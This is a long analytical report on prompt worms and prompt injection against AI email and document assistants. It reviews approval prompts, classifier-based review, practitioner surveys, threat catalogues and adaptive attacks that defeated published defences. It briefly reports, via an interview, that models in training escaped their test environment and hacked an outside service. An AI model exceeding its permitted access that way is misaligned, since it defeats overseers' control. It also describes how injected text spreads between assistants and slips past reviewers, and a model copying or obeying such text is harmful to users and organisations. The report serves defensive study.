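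People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than security, but they do show that somebody read the plan. The purchasing manager could probably judge a plan to reply to six named suppliers more easily than six separate requests to send mail. As with CaMeL, however, approving the recipients in advance would not control what the replies contained.

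Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough. In one group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group asked to review all eighteen actions. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps people who have chosen to be asked feel that they have already taken precautions, but the study cannot establish the reason. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause the fatigue that more selective prompting is meant to prevent.

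Auto mode takes the idea further and asks a person only when the automated review has problems, such as blocking three actions in a row. Its design partly answers the objection that an attacker can deceive the reviewer along with the agent. Anthropic gives the classifier that reviews actions the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text on a hostile page cannot influence it directly. In an early test, the classifier still missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

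That protection is weaker against a prompt worm. To judge a proposed email, the reviewer has to read its text. If the agent has copied the injected passage into the email, the reviewer will read that passage too.

A person reading the same reply is at least unlikely to obey it. A well-chosen approval prompt would appear for the purchasing manager when a reply repeats a long passage from an outside message or quotes a file that no supplier should see. It would show the whole reply as plain text, including anything the mail program hides, along with the source of the repeated passage. Most products would have to start recording where text comes from before they could show her that source.

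## The view that industry is unprepared, and the surveys behind it

Some security specialists think the industry has many gaps like that missing record of sources and has had plenty of time to close them. Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, and Ariel Herbert-Voss, formerly of OpenAI, both argued in October 2026 that defenders were doing too little about AI-driven worms. Those worms break into devices, so the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to prompt worms. Since 2020, researchers have also asked practitioners what they know about attacks on AI systems and what they do about them. The answers support some parts of the specialists' criticism better than others.

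### Two warnings about AI worms

Saxe spent four years at Meta, where he founded the team that tests how well the company's most advanced models can hack, and was Meta's technical lead for AI security when he left. In an article republished by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, he compares AI worms to "every other wave of cyber-attacks" and worries that people in cybersecurity are not taking the risk seriously enough. Herbert-Voss, an early security expert at OpenAI, is more concerned about resources. According to the article, Herbert-Voss thinks that existing cybersecurity infrastructure is not ready for such worms to spread and that security teams need more help to fix problems.

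The article was about a report Anthropic published on 12 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the report combined separate experiments. In one, researchers ran a mid-sized model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 200-token email takes more than eight minutes to write. In another, a very large model copied files between eight simulated devices, each with an open port that required no password, and set up a small model on each. The large model succeeded on all eight in four of five trials, but it ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it.

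Anthropic did not show a small model spreading by itself across household devices. It thinks small models could do this by the end of the year, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

Other experts were less worried. Jonas Guan, who helped build the University of Toronto's AI-driven worm, said that Anthropic's version moves very slowly and that worms behave in predictable ways that defenders can detect and block. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dismissed the work as "nifty stunt hacking". Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but thinks they will mainly make existing kinds of attack cheaper.

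Guan's reasons for calm are weaker for a prompt worm because its messages look like an assistant's ordinary work. Herbert-Voss's remedy also works better against AI-driven worms than against prompt worms. Extra staff can patch more machines, but they cannot search records that a vendor's product does not keep.

Saxe and Herbert-Voss both have a commercial interest in the subject. Saxe recently co-founded Abundant Security, and Herbert-Voss runs RunSybil, an AI security startup. Guerrero-Saade's employer also sells security products, so a commercial interest doesn't reliably predict which side an expert takes.

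### Why the complaint fits prompt injection

Saxe made a more detailed case in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, an interview about how models that OpenAI was training broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models had escaped within OpenAI before. OpenAI detected those escapes and wrongly thought it had fixed the problem. Saxe said that Anthropic, Meta and others had had similar incidents over the previous year or so. He was troubled that the industry knew this could happen and still did not take basic measures to prevent it.

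Prompt injection has a similar history in some ways. Researchers have warned about it since 2022 and demonstrated an email worm in 2024. Yet Microsoft's two changes to Copilot for Word did not stop Måløy's worm, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe no defence meant specifically to stop a model from copying an injected prompt.

A lack of incident reporting also slows research. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told the news agency AFP that outsiders learn only what AI developers are willing to release. In the interview, published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, he said academics then have to spend time understanding a threat before they can work on countermeasures. He wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory.

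The comparison is unfair to the model developers in one respect, because OpenAI and Google have clearly taken the problem seriously. They have spent years training models against injection and publish a good deal about how they do it. The charge of unpreparedness is more plausible for the many organisations that deploy their products. Staff at these organisations may never have heard of the attack, or may have heard of it and done little. Interviews and surveys can help distinguish these cases, but only an attack or a realistic test can show whether a safeguard works.

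### Studies of older attacks

The first studies predate products like Copilot and concern adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on systems that learn from data. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data used to train a model. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by disguising malware as a harmless file. Other attacks extract private training data from a trained model. Prompt injection resembles evasion in some ways, but these studies mostly cover attacks on models that sort or predict things and can't take actions such as sending email.

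In 2020, Kumar and colleagues carried out the first study of this kind, interviewing two people at each of 28 organisations, one who developed machine-learning models and one responsible for security. According to the summary in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021), most of the companies had neither the tools nor the know-how to protect machine-learning systems, and still concentrated on traditional security.

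Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021). Most did not adequately understand how to secure a system in production, and the interviewees often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. More than a third felt insecure about such attacks. This worry had some basis, since the researchers also found evidence of partly automated fraud against working systems. However, the interviewees tended to think about the security of a whole workflow, while most academic research looked at one model at a time. That habit would be useful against prompt worms, which spread through the connections between programs.

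Boenisch and colleagues ran an online questionnaire from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 completed it, and 83 practitioners remained after the researchers excluded students. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the study as interviews with 72 participants.

In that survey, 24% of the practitioners had never heard of any of the four attacks it described. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning, but was no higher among people with more advanced degrees. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university, while most had learned about it through practice or private study. Actual awareness was probably lower, because people with no interest in security had little reason to finish an unpaid questionnaire about it.

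The largest of these studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is a reasonable way to spend a security budget, but it works poorly for a new kind of attack. Confirmed injection attacks on working agents are still few, so if this pattern holds, most companies would wait to prepare. A prompt worm could then reach many of them before their own experience gave them reason to act.

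Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* to find out why defences were so rare. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Almost none of them had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards.

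One reason was that nobody required the participants to learn about the attacks. They had to keep up with a fast-moving field and studied what their projects, clients or degrees demanded, which almost never included this subject. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the topic at university and could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. One participant, who worked for a defence contractor, did deal with such attacks, but the team had to persuade its data suppliers that the attacks were real.

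Another part was that machine-learning and security teams worked separately, and it was unclear which of them was supposed to protect the models. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

The gaps in knowledge may be weak evidence about 2026. Someone who had never heard of data poisoning in 2020 may well have read about prompt injection since, and a company that buys an email assistant doesn't train any models itself. The organisational problem is more likely to have lasted. In the purchasing manager's company, for example, the IT department might choose the assistant, the purchasing department decide what it does, and the security team find out later.

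Kakkad and colleagues ran a more recent survey, but it had only 12 respondents, recruited through a 2023 conference and a university alumni board. One person's answer can change a result by more than eight percentage points. At least one of the paper's figures is also odd: it reports that about 95% had worked with machine-learning algorithms, which no whole number of people out of 12 can produce. Respondents with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This agrees with what Mink and colleagues heard, but the study is too small to strengthen that finding much. The questions it reports are mostly about the older attacks. For example, five of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks thought poisoning best described how someone might attack one.

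The same paper includes a second study, of 15 students interested in security competitions. Nine had learned about website attacks from such competitions, and one had learned about adversarial machine learning.

### What security operations staff say

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for judging preparedness. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, respond to them, and would have to notice a prompt worm. Seven were analysts, nine were engineers, six were managers or security chiefs, and three were red-teamers.

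The study was mainly about how SOCs use language models in their own work. Participants listed possible uses, drew a workflow that included a model, and then argued against their own design. Near the end, the interviewer showed them five risks: hallucination, bias, over-reliance, data leakage, and models becoming outdated. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of each and suggested countermeasures.

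The researchers left prompt injection off this list because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using language models rather than particular attacks. Participants kept bringing it up anyway, along with data poisoning, and the researchers eventually gave these attacks their own heading. This is better evidence of awareness than a questionnaire answer because nobody had suggested the topic, although participants were already in a long conversation about what could go wrong with language models. The researchers report that "many" participants raised attacks of this kind, but they give no separate count for prompt injection. Participants didn't rate injection because it wasn't on the list, so the ratings don't show whether they considered it more or less serious than over-reliance, which was rated highest.

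Practitioners disagreed about how much prompt injection mattered. One analyst thought that an injection could take over a model completely and make it insert malicious code, and said that no reliable defence existed. An engineer considered the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. A red-teamer objected to the similar idea that running a model on the company's own servers removes the danger, because the model is a target wherever it runs.

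The engineer's distinction is sensible for direct injection, but it could mislead a company about indirect injection. Only the purchasing manager can use her assistant, but anyone who knows her address can send it text. A better test is whose text the model reads. Most participants recommended running the model in-house because this keeps the company's data away from an outside provider, but it does not change whose text the model reads.

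Red-teamers were especially concerned about models with powerful permissions. One had found a badly configured Copilot that gave access to all employees' salaries. No prompt injection was involved, but an attacker who hijacked that assistant could have asked for the same data. Thurner and colleagues separate what participants had experienced, which includes the salary case, from what they expected, which includes the remarks about prompt injection. Some participants mentioned demonstrations of prompt injection, but the paper does not describe anyone handling such an attack at work.

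The red-teamer who warned about in-house models also asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks". A playbook is a written procedure for analysts to follow in a given kind of emergency. SOCs already have them for familiar attacks, and for a hijacked email account the usual steps would be to reset the password and disconnect the computer. Neither step would stop a prompt worm, because the manager's password was never stolen, and the infected message would still be in her mailbox, and in the mailboxes of everyone who received a copy, when her computer came back online. A playbook for a prompt worm would have to begin by stopping the assistants from sending anything, so somebody must know how to do that and have the authority to do it.

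Even a written playbook may be too vague to help. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier research that found many existing playbooks lack clarity and detail, especially for less experienced analysts, who may be the ones on duty at night.

These interviews support Herbert-Voss's view more than Saxe's. At least in this group, people took attacks on language models seriously enough to raise them without being asked. They said they lacked procedures, suitable data and people who understand the models.

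### Safeguards that stay on paper

Thurner and colleagues also found a gap between the safeguards that participants recommended and the ones they used. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training models further on security data, but none had done it. Many recommended running models in-house, while 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models at work. One security chief said that employees had sent company data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT, bypassing the company's safeguards.

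The recommended safeguards were for problems other than prompt injection, so this isn't evidence that companies recommend injection defences and then fail to install them. Participants' favourite recommendation was retrieval, because it reduces hallucination. Retrieval would give a SOC's model better information but also expose it to more text from outside, which can make prompt injection worse. Morris II got from the mailbox into the model's context through retrieval.

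SOCs are unusually exposed to prompt injection because their work consists largely of reading what attackers have written. One analyst's team had built a tool that used a language model to examine more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filters, and was pleasantly surprised by how well it recognised phishing. Any of those emails could have contained instructions for the model. If an attacker's instructions made such a tool classify a message as harmless, the team would see no alarm. Participants already feared missed attacks more than false alarms, although they mostly blamed analysts who trust a model too much.

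The usual protection was human review, which most participants described as standing practice. They also knew its weaknesses. One manager expected that people would skip a review because the model had been right so far, and keep skipping reviews until the model was making most of the decisions without anyone having chosen this. Another asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. Mink and colleagues had found the same uncertainty about responsibility among data scientists three years earlier.

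None of this stopped them from adopting the technology. Many participants said that attackers and competitors were already using language models, so their organisations had little choice. An engineer at a company with more than 10,000 employees described immense pressure to adopt the models and said there was "no turning back now". All but one participant distrusted the companies that provide the models. Thurner and colleagues worry that competition will bring language models into SOCs before adequate safeguards are in place. Saxe makes a similar complaint about the AI companies themselves.

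The study probably overstates how much SOC staff in general know. The researchers wanted people with practical experience of language models and rejected three volunteers who had none. The participants were unpaid and presumably interested in the subject. Nineteen of the 25 worked in the EU. The interviews took place over 16 months, during which agents changed a great deal. The last was in April 2026, about three months before Måløy published the Word worm. Some participants might give different answers now.

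### How the question changes the answer

In Boenisch and colleagues' survey of 83 people, 65% said that securing their machine-learning models was "important" or "very important". But when asked whether they were familiar with four attacks, each listed with a short explanation, 24% had heard of none. The first result alone would suggest that the profession takes security seriously, while the second alone would suggest that a quarter of its members don't know the basic threats.

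Respondents who rated security as important were not noticeably better informed than the rest. The correlation between their importance ratings and their knowledge was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave the answer that sounded right, because they had read in the introduction that the survey was about security and privacy awareness.

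Preparedness looks lower still when researchers ask what people have done. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, slightly more than half of the participants knew about attacks on machine learning, but only one in 21 had put a defence in place. Asking whether something is a threat makes preparedness look higher, because people can say yes without having done anything about it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* cites a study by Mirsky and colleagues in which 22 organisations judged 24 of 33 ways of using AI for attacks to be a significant threat. This result shows a high level of concern, but not what the organisations did next.

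Recruitment also affects the answers. Mink and colleagues did not mention security when they advertised, and they let participants describe their work before raising the subject themselves, to see whether anyone brought it up. This may be one reason their results look worse than those of the other studies. The four studies whose methods are easiest to compare differed as follows.

| Study | Who asked | Who answered | How the researchers found them | Payment |
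|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues | Two Fraunhofer research institutes and a Berlin university | 83 machine-learning practitioners | Websites and social media, for a survey on security and privacy | None |
| Mink and colleagues | Universities and a research centre in the US and Germany | 21 data scientists and engineers | A freelance job offer that did not mention security | $89 |
| Thurner and colleagues | German universities and research institutes, with one in California | 25 SOC staff | Personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, for a study of language models in SOCs | None |
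| Kakkad and colleagues | Three universities, two of them in the US | 12 professionals in security or machine learning | A cybersecurity conference and an alumni board | $5 |

Academic researchers designed all four studies, so no seller of injection filters chose the questions. Germany's federal research ministry and a company, nicos AG, supported Thurner's work on his study. A German research foundation and two German research centres or programmes also contributed.

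A survey about prompt injection could go wrong in the same way as the importance question. Suppose a researcher asks the purchasing manager's company whether it has safeguards against injection. The IT department can truthfully say yes, because the vendor's product includes a classifier. If the researcher instead asks whether an email from a stranger could make the assistant send a reply that nobody has read, the truthful answer may also be yes. The same company, with the same assistant, would count as prepared under the first question and unprepared under the second.

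None of these studies reports a question about self-propagation. The older ones cover attacks that don't copy themselves. Thurner and colleagues left attacks off their list, and the remarks they report about injection concern a single model that an attacker takes over or misuses. These studies therefore don't show how many organisations have considered, or planned for, an injected prompt spreading from one of their assistants to another.

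A useful survey question on this would be about something the company can test. For example, could the security team find every copy of a given passage in the company's mail and shared files within a day, and stop all the AI assistants from sending messages during the search? A team that answers yes can check by planting a harmless passage in a few test mailboxes and timing the search.

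## Whether threat models include injection and propagation

A security team would run that kind of search only if someone on it had already considered how a passage might spread between assistants. Companies usually record such thinking in a threat model, a written account of what they want to protect, who might attack it and how, and what they do about each kind of attack. A product's threat model is normally internal, so outsiders rely mostly on other published documents. Public catalogues list attacks that anyone building a system should consider. The developers of the largest models also publish safety frameworks, which describe when a model would need stronger safeguards, and system cards, which report tests on a particular model.

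### What the catalogues list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection (LLM01) has ranked first in every edition since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note, and it remains first in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August. None of the other nine entries, as listed by SC Media, is specifically about self-replication.

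The ranking depends more on practitioners' judgement than on recorded attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges that injection would not make the list if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers were trying. The ranking is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry about injection, but weak evidence of how often it happens. OWASP advises designers to assume that the model will eventually follow hostile instructions, and to limit both what it can do and, most relevant to prompt worms, where its outputs can go.

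OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents on 9 December, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. According to the software company Respan, the older list covers a model that is a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and a memory of its own. OWASP recommends reading both, because many incidents span the two. For example, the purchasing manager's assistant falls under both lists whenever it summarises an email and then answers it.

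Four of the ten entries in the agentic list are relevant to a prompt worm. The incidents in the table are the ones named in the list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Entry | Incident named | Part of a prompt worm it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | An assistant obeys the passage |
| ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory | The passage waits in stored text |
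| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None | The passage travels from one agent to another |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | None | One compromised agent affects many others |

OWASP's definition of ASI01, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, includes "forced agent-to-agent messages", so OWASP clearly considered injection between agents. The other descriptions fit a worm less well. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI07 in terms of spoofed messages, which fake their sender. The natural remedy is to verify the sender, but a worm's message would pass that check because it really does come from the supplier's assistant. They describe ASI08 in terms of false signals moving through automated pipelines, but an ordinary false signal, such as a wrong stock level, does not carry an instruction to copy itself. A team could therefore address both risks as the announcement describes them without asking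 whether its assistants reproduce what they read. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also write that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name incidents for only six, which do not include ASI07 or ASI08, the two closest to spread.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has an entry for self-propagating prompts in ATLAS, its catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. Entry AML.T0061, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, defines the attack as an injection that makes a model reproduce the prompt in its output, which lets the prompt reach other models and persist on the system. Attackers usually combine it with other malicious instructions, such as one to leak data. This description is close to Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's formal definition.

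PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, an outside copy of the MITRE ATLAS entry, lists three mitigations, marks the attack as demonstrated and files it under "Persistence", the category for ways of remaining inside a system. That category suits an injection that stays in one assistant's memory, but it may mislead defenders who work through the catalogue by category, because they also have to look for a prompt worm in other people's mailboxes. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, uses "lateral movement" for an intruder moving from one machine to the next, which would describe a worm better. The ATLAS case study on Morris II, which PromptRiskDB's *Morris II Worm* reproduces, breaks the attack into seven steps and classifies it as an exercise.

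MITRE also runs D3FEND, which catalogues defences and links them to attacks through the files, accounts and other objects that both involve. Nobody has yet defined any such objects for AML.T0061, prompt self-replication, so an engineer who looks it up there will find only the definition and an invitation to contribute.

The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates direct from indirect injection, as OWASP and ATLAS do. Damianakis and Psounis find that the three have little else in common, because each sorts attacks by a different principle. They classify an injection that one agent sends to another as a familiar technique in a new channel. That makes sense for studying wording, since the same persuasive wording may work on both models. But how far an injection spreads depends on the channel, which their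 scheme deliberately leaves out.

According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in agentic systems refers to OWASP's guide to agentic threats. They also list the expert board that reviewed OWASP's work, which included two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team and NIST's Apostol Vassilev. This cooperation probably improves the catalogues. But because the organisations share sources and reviewers, agreement between their catalogues is weaker evidence of wide awareness than it first appears.

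*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for outside advice on agent security, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. It lists self-replicating prompt worms among the attacks for which the frameworks offer few established countermeasures, which is consistent with MITRE's empty D3FEND page. OWASP's agentic work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%.

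That percentage is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat, but a framework can't cover 65.3% of threats overall unless it covers at least that share of one category. Both results could be true if 65.3% is an average score of about 1.96 on their three-point scale, just below the 2 they set as the expected minimum. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered nothing would then score 33%. The list of threats also has a weakness, because a language model drafted about 1,700 candidates and a single certified professional did the initial review. The ranking of frameworks may still be right, but the 65.3% figure isn't good evidence that OWASP's list deals with two-thirds of a company's risks.

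### What the model developers test

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are built around dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Susceptibility to injection does not fit this approach well, because it is a weakness whose importance depends on the product. A threshold for hacking skill would be relevant to AI-driven worms but not to prompt worms.

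System cards are a more natural place to discuss prompt injection, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra treats it as something to test for. Anthropic and Google also test their models or products against it.

The developers have also considered several of the routes a prompt worm would use. In the published rankings that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, messages from subordinate agents, uploaded files and notes the system automatically saved to memory have no authority. Vendors differ on the model's own earlier replies, and some give them a little authority. A model that followed these rankings perfectly would never obey a passage passed on by another assistant.

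A model can ignore an instruction and still reproduce it, for example by quoting an email in full, and a weaker assistant may then obey the copy. A test that measures only obedience would count this as a successful defense. OpenAI's simulated message board has this limit, but it would still provide most of what a test of spread needs. OpenAI could search each agent's posts for the planted instruction, give those posts to a fresh agent, and count how often the second agent both obeys the instruction and copies it.

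### Whom the published threat models describe

Academic papers on attacks usually specify what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners whether such attackers could exist in their companies. They looked at six attacks on models, including poisoning the training data, disguising an input and copying a model by sending it many queries, but not prompt injection.

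The conditions for all six attacks occurred in practice, but the papers often assumed the attacker had more access or control than is realistic. Many papers on poisoning assume the attacker controls a larger share of the training data than an outsider could. Papers on copying a model often assume more queries than a company would allow. At most of the companies, people could either query the model and see its answers or not access it at all.

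Indirect injection requires little more than the purchasing manager's email address. The attacker doesn't need training data or knowledge of which model reads her mail, though either might help. A team that learned about AI attacks from the older papers might therefore underestimate injection by grouping it with attacks that require unusual access.

The attacker's goals also fit the older scheme only in part. Security researchers conventionally divide goals into breaching confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing the price list breaches confidentiality, and halving the figures in a report breaches integrity. Spreading the prompt is not one of these goals, but it multiplies whichever harm the prompt carries. A threat model arranged by goal can therefore list every consequence of a prompt worm without listing the worm itself.

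Grosse and colleagues also point out that most academic work examines a model by itself, while companies embed models in larger systems. A prompt worm exists only in the larger system. Their survey can't show whether deployers of email assistants have noticed this mismatch, because they excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, a reasonable choice in a study of how companies build models. Among the people they did survey, those who knew more about AI security did not work on systems with noticeably different exposure to attack, so knowing about an attack evidently does not guarantee that somebody will change the system.

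*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences. It sorts the threats by severity, by type of product, and by design choices such as where the prompts come from and which resources the system can reach. The sorting is meant to help companies, which have limited resources and cannot easily tell which of so many threats apply to them. The paper mentions zero-click AI worms among the recent attacks that prompted the review.

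This also explains how a deployer could read a catalogue carefully and still leave out spread. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions from a fixed product list and saves nothing. An injection could make it give a silly answer, but no other model would read that answer, so the company could reasonably leave self-replication out of its threat model. That decision would no longer be right if the company connected the chatbot to a shared mailbox a year later. Moia and colleagues' design choices would help the team notice that the inputs had changed, but the team would also have to record where the outputs now go to judge whether an attack could spread.

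### A document assistant, drawn twice

OWASP also publishes a guide for people who build and defend agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), which takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team building, how could it fail, how will the team respond, and is that response good enough? Engineers commonly answer the first by diagramming how data moves through the product. They can then check the diagram with a method such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. OWASP warns that such methods come from traditional security and need to be extended for AI.

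Suppose the purchasing manager's company also buys a document assistant. Staff keep their own files and their suppliers' files in a shared folder. When the manager asks for a quarterly report, the assistant searches the folder, puts the most relevant files into the model's context with her request, and writes a new document. The team's drawing might look like this:

```
shared folder → search → context → model → new report → manager
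```

The team then looks for places where an outsider's text can enter, and finds the suppliers' files. A hostile passage in one of them could make the model change the figures (tampering) or put one supplier's prices into a report that the manager will send to another (disclosure). The team decides to mark outside files as untrusted, instruct the model not to obey them, and have the manager check the totals and recipients. These decisions are sensible, and the team could honestly answer yes to the fourth question.

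But the manager saves the report in the shared folder, where the assistant can find it the next time somebody asks for one. The drawing needs another arrow:

```
shared folder → search → context → model → new report → manager
      ↑                                         |
      └───────────────── saved ─────────────────┘
```

The difference is easy to state in the notation used earlier. Let D₁ be the contents of the folder when the manager asks for her report, s her request together with the vendor's instructions, and x₁ the text that the search finds in D₁. The model G produces the report

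y₁ = G(s || x₁)

and the first drawing ends there. The second drawing adds a step in which the report joins the folder:

D₂ = D₁ ∪ {y₁}

The next search covers D₂. If x₁ contained a self-replicating prompt, y₁ probably does too, so the folder now has two infected files instead of one.

The number of further infected reports depends on how people use the folder. Let k be the average number of later reports that draw on an infected one, and c the chance that the model copies the prompt each time. The reproduction number is k × c. If k is 4 and c is one-half, each infected report leads to two more on average. After three further rounds the company has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 infected reports, whereas the first drawing would have led the team to expect one.

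The team's safeguards also work less well when the prompt comes in again through the saved report. That report comes from the manager's own account, so the rule for outside files does not apply to it. Checking the totals may catch altered figures, but it will not catch a prompt that has so far only copied itself. STRIDE has no category for spread, so the team is much more likely to notice the problem from the drawing than from the checklist.

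Once the arrow is there, the team has more to find out:

- Which assistants can search the place where this one saves its work, and whose are they?
- When the assistant uses an outside file, does the new report keep a mark showing that it did, or does it count as internal from then on?
- Can the assistant write text that a reader would not see?
- How many later reports usually draw on one report? The search logs may already contain the answer.
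- If somebody finds an infected file, can the team trace everything made from it, including copies that people renamed or pasted into other documents?
- Could the assistant leave its own earlier reports out of the search unless a user asks for them, and how much would people miss them?
- Who can switch the search off on a Sunday?

The question about leaving out earlier reports could matter most, because leaving them out would reduce k without anybody having to recognise the hostile passage. In the example, the outbreak would shrink if k fell below 2. The drawback is that last quarter's report is often the best source for this quarter's.

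Other products contain loops that are harder to see. An assistant with long-term memory reads its own old notes. The email assistant's loop passes through another company when its reply goes to a supplier, whose assistant sends an answer back to the manager's mailbox. A team will miss the supplier's part of this loop if its diagram stops at the edge of its own network. To avoid this, the team can follow each output until it reaches a place where no model will read it, though a report in a shared folder or an email to a supplier may no longer reach such a place.

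The number of deployers who have made a drawing like this is unknown, and the surveys of practitioners did not cover the question. In its guide, OWASP urges readers to address agentic threats in their own threat models. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to OWASP's threat guide or build it into products, and that GoDaddy runs OWASP's proposed naming service for agents. This is OWASP's own account of its influence, and it concerns companies that build technology for others. When it launched the agentic list, OWASP also announced a challenge that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice, presumably because it did not expect publication to be enough.

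A catalogue entry therefore shows that the people who wrote it know about an attack. MITRE's entry on self-replicating prompts doesn't show whether any company with a document assistant has read it. A deployer that has used the entry should be able to produce its own drawing, including the arrow from the saved report back to the folder.

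## Whether the mitigations withstand attackers who adapt

A deployer that has found the loop in its document assistant still has to choose safeguards. The usual evidence for how well each one works is a percentage from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with attacks planted in them. AgentDojo, one of the most widely used benchmarks for agents, has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attack. Its standard attack uses the same prewritten passage in every test, whereas a real attacker who wants the purchasing manager's price list can rewrite the passage whenever it fails.

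### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

A defence can pass a fixed test by detecting features specific to the test's attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that many defences react to superficial features of the standard attack text. A filter that has learned to flag urgent commands may let the same request through when it is worded like a routine office note.

A defence can also look effective because the model itself already resists the attack. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence that Ma and colleagues added to that model would have looked close to perfect.

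Some tests are very narrow. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in its data. Jia and colleagues point out that the developers of these methods tested them mainly by checking whether an injection could make the model print one particular phrase. Larger benchmarks can also lack variety. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injected text, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of them. They also generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases, and some variants exposed successful attacks that the originals had missed.

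An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker respond to the defence. The tester tries injections, scores them, revises the most promising ones, and repeats until one works or the budget runs out. The result is usually the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded, so it depends not only on the defence but also on how skilled the attacker was, how many tries they had and what they could see.

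Even a test against adaptive attacks can be too weak. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 image-recognition researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. The original papers for most of these had reported near-zero attack success rates. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks.

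| Kind of defence | Defences | Test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
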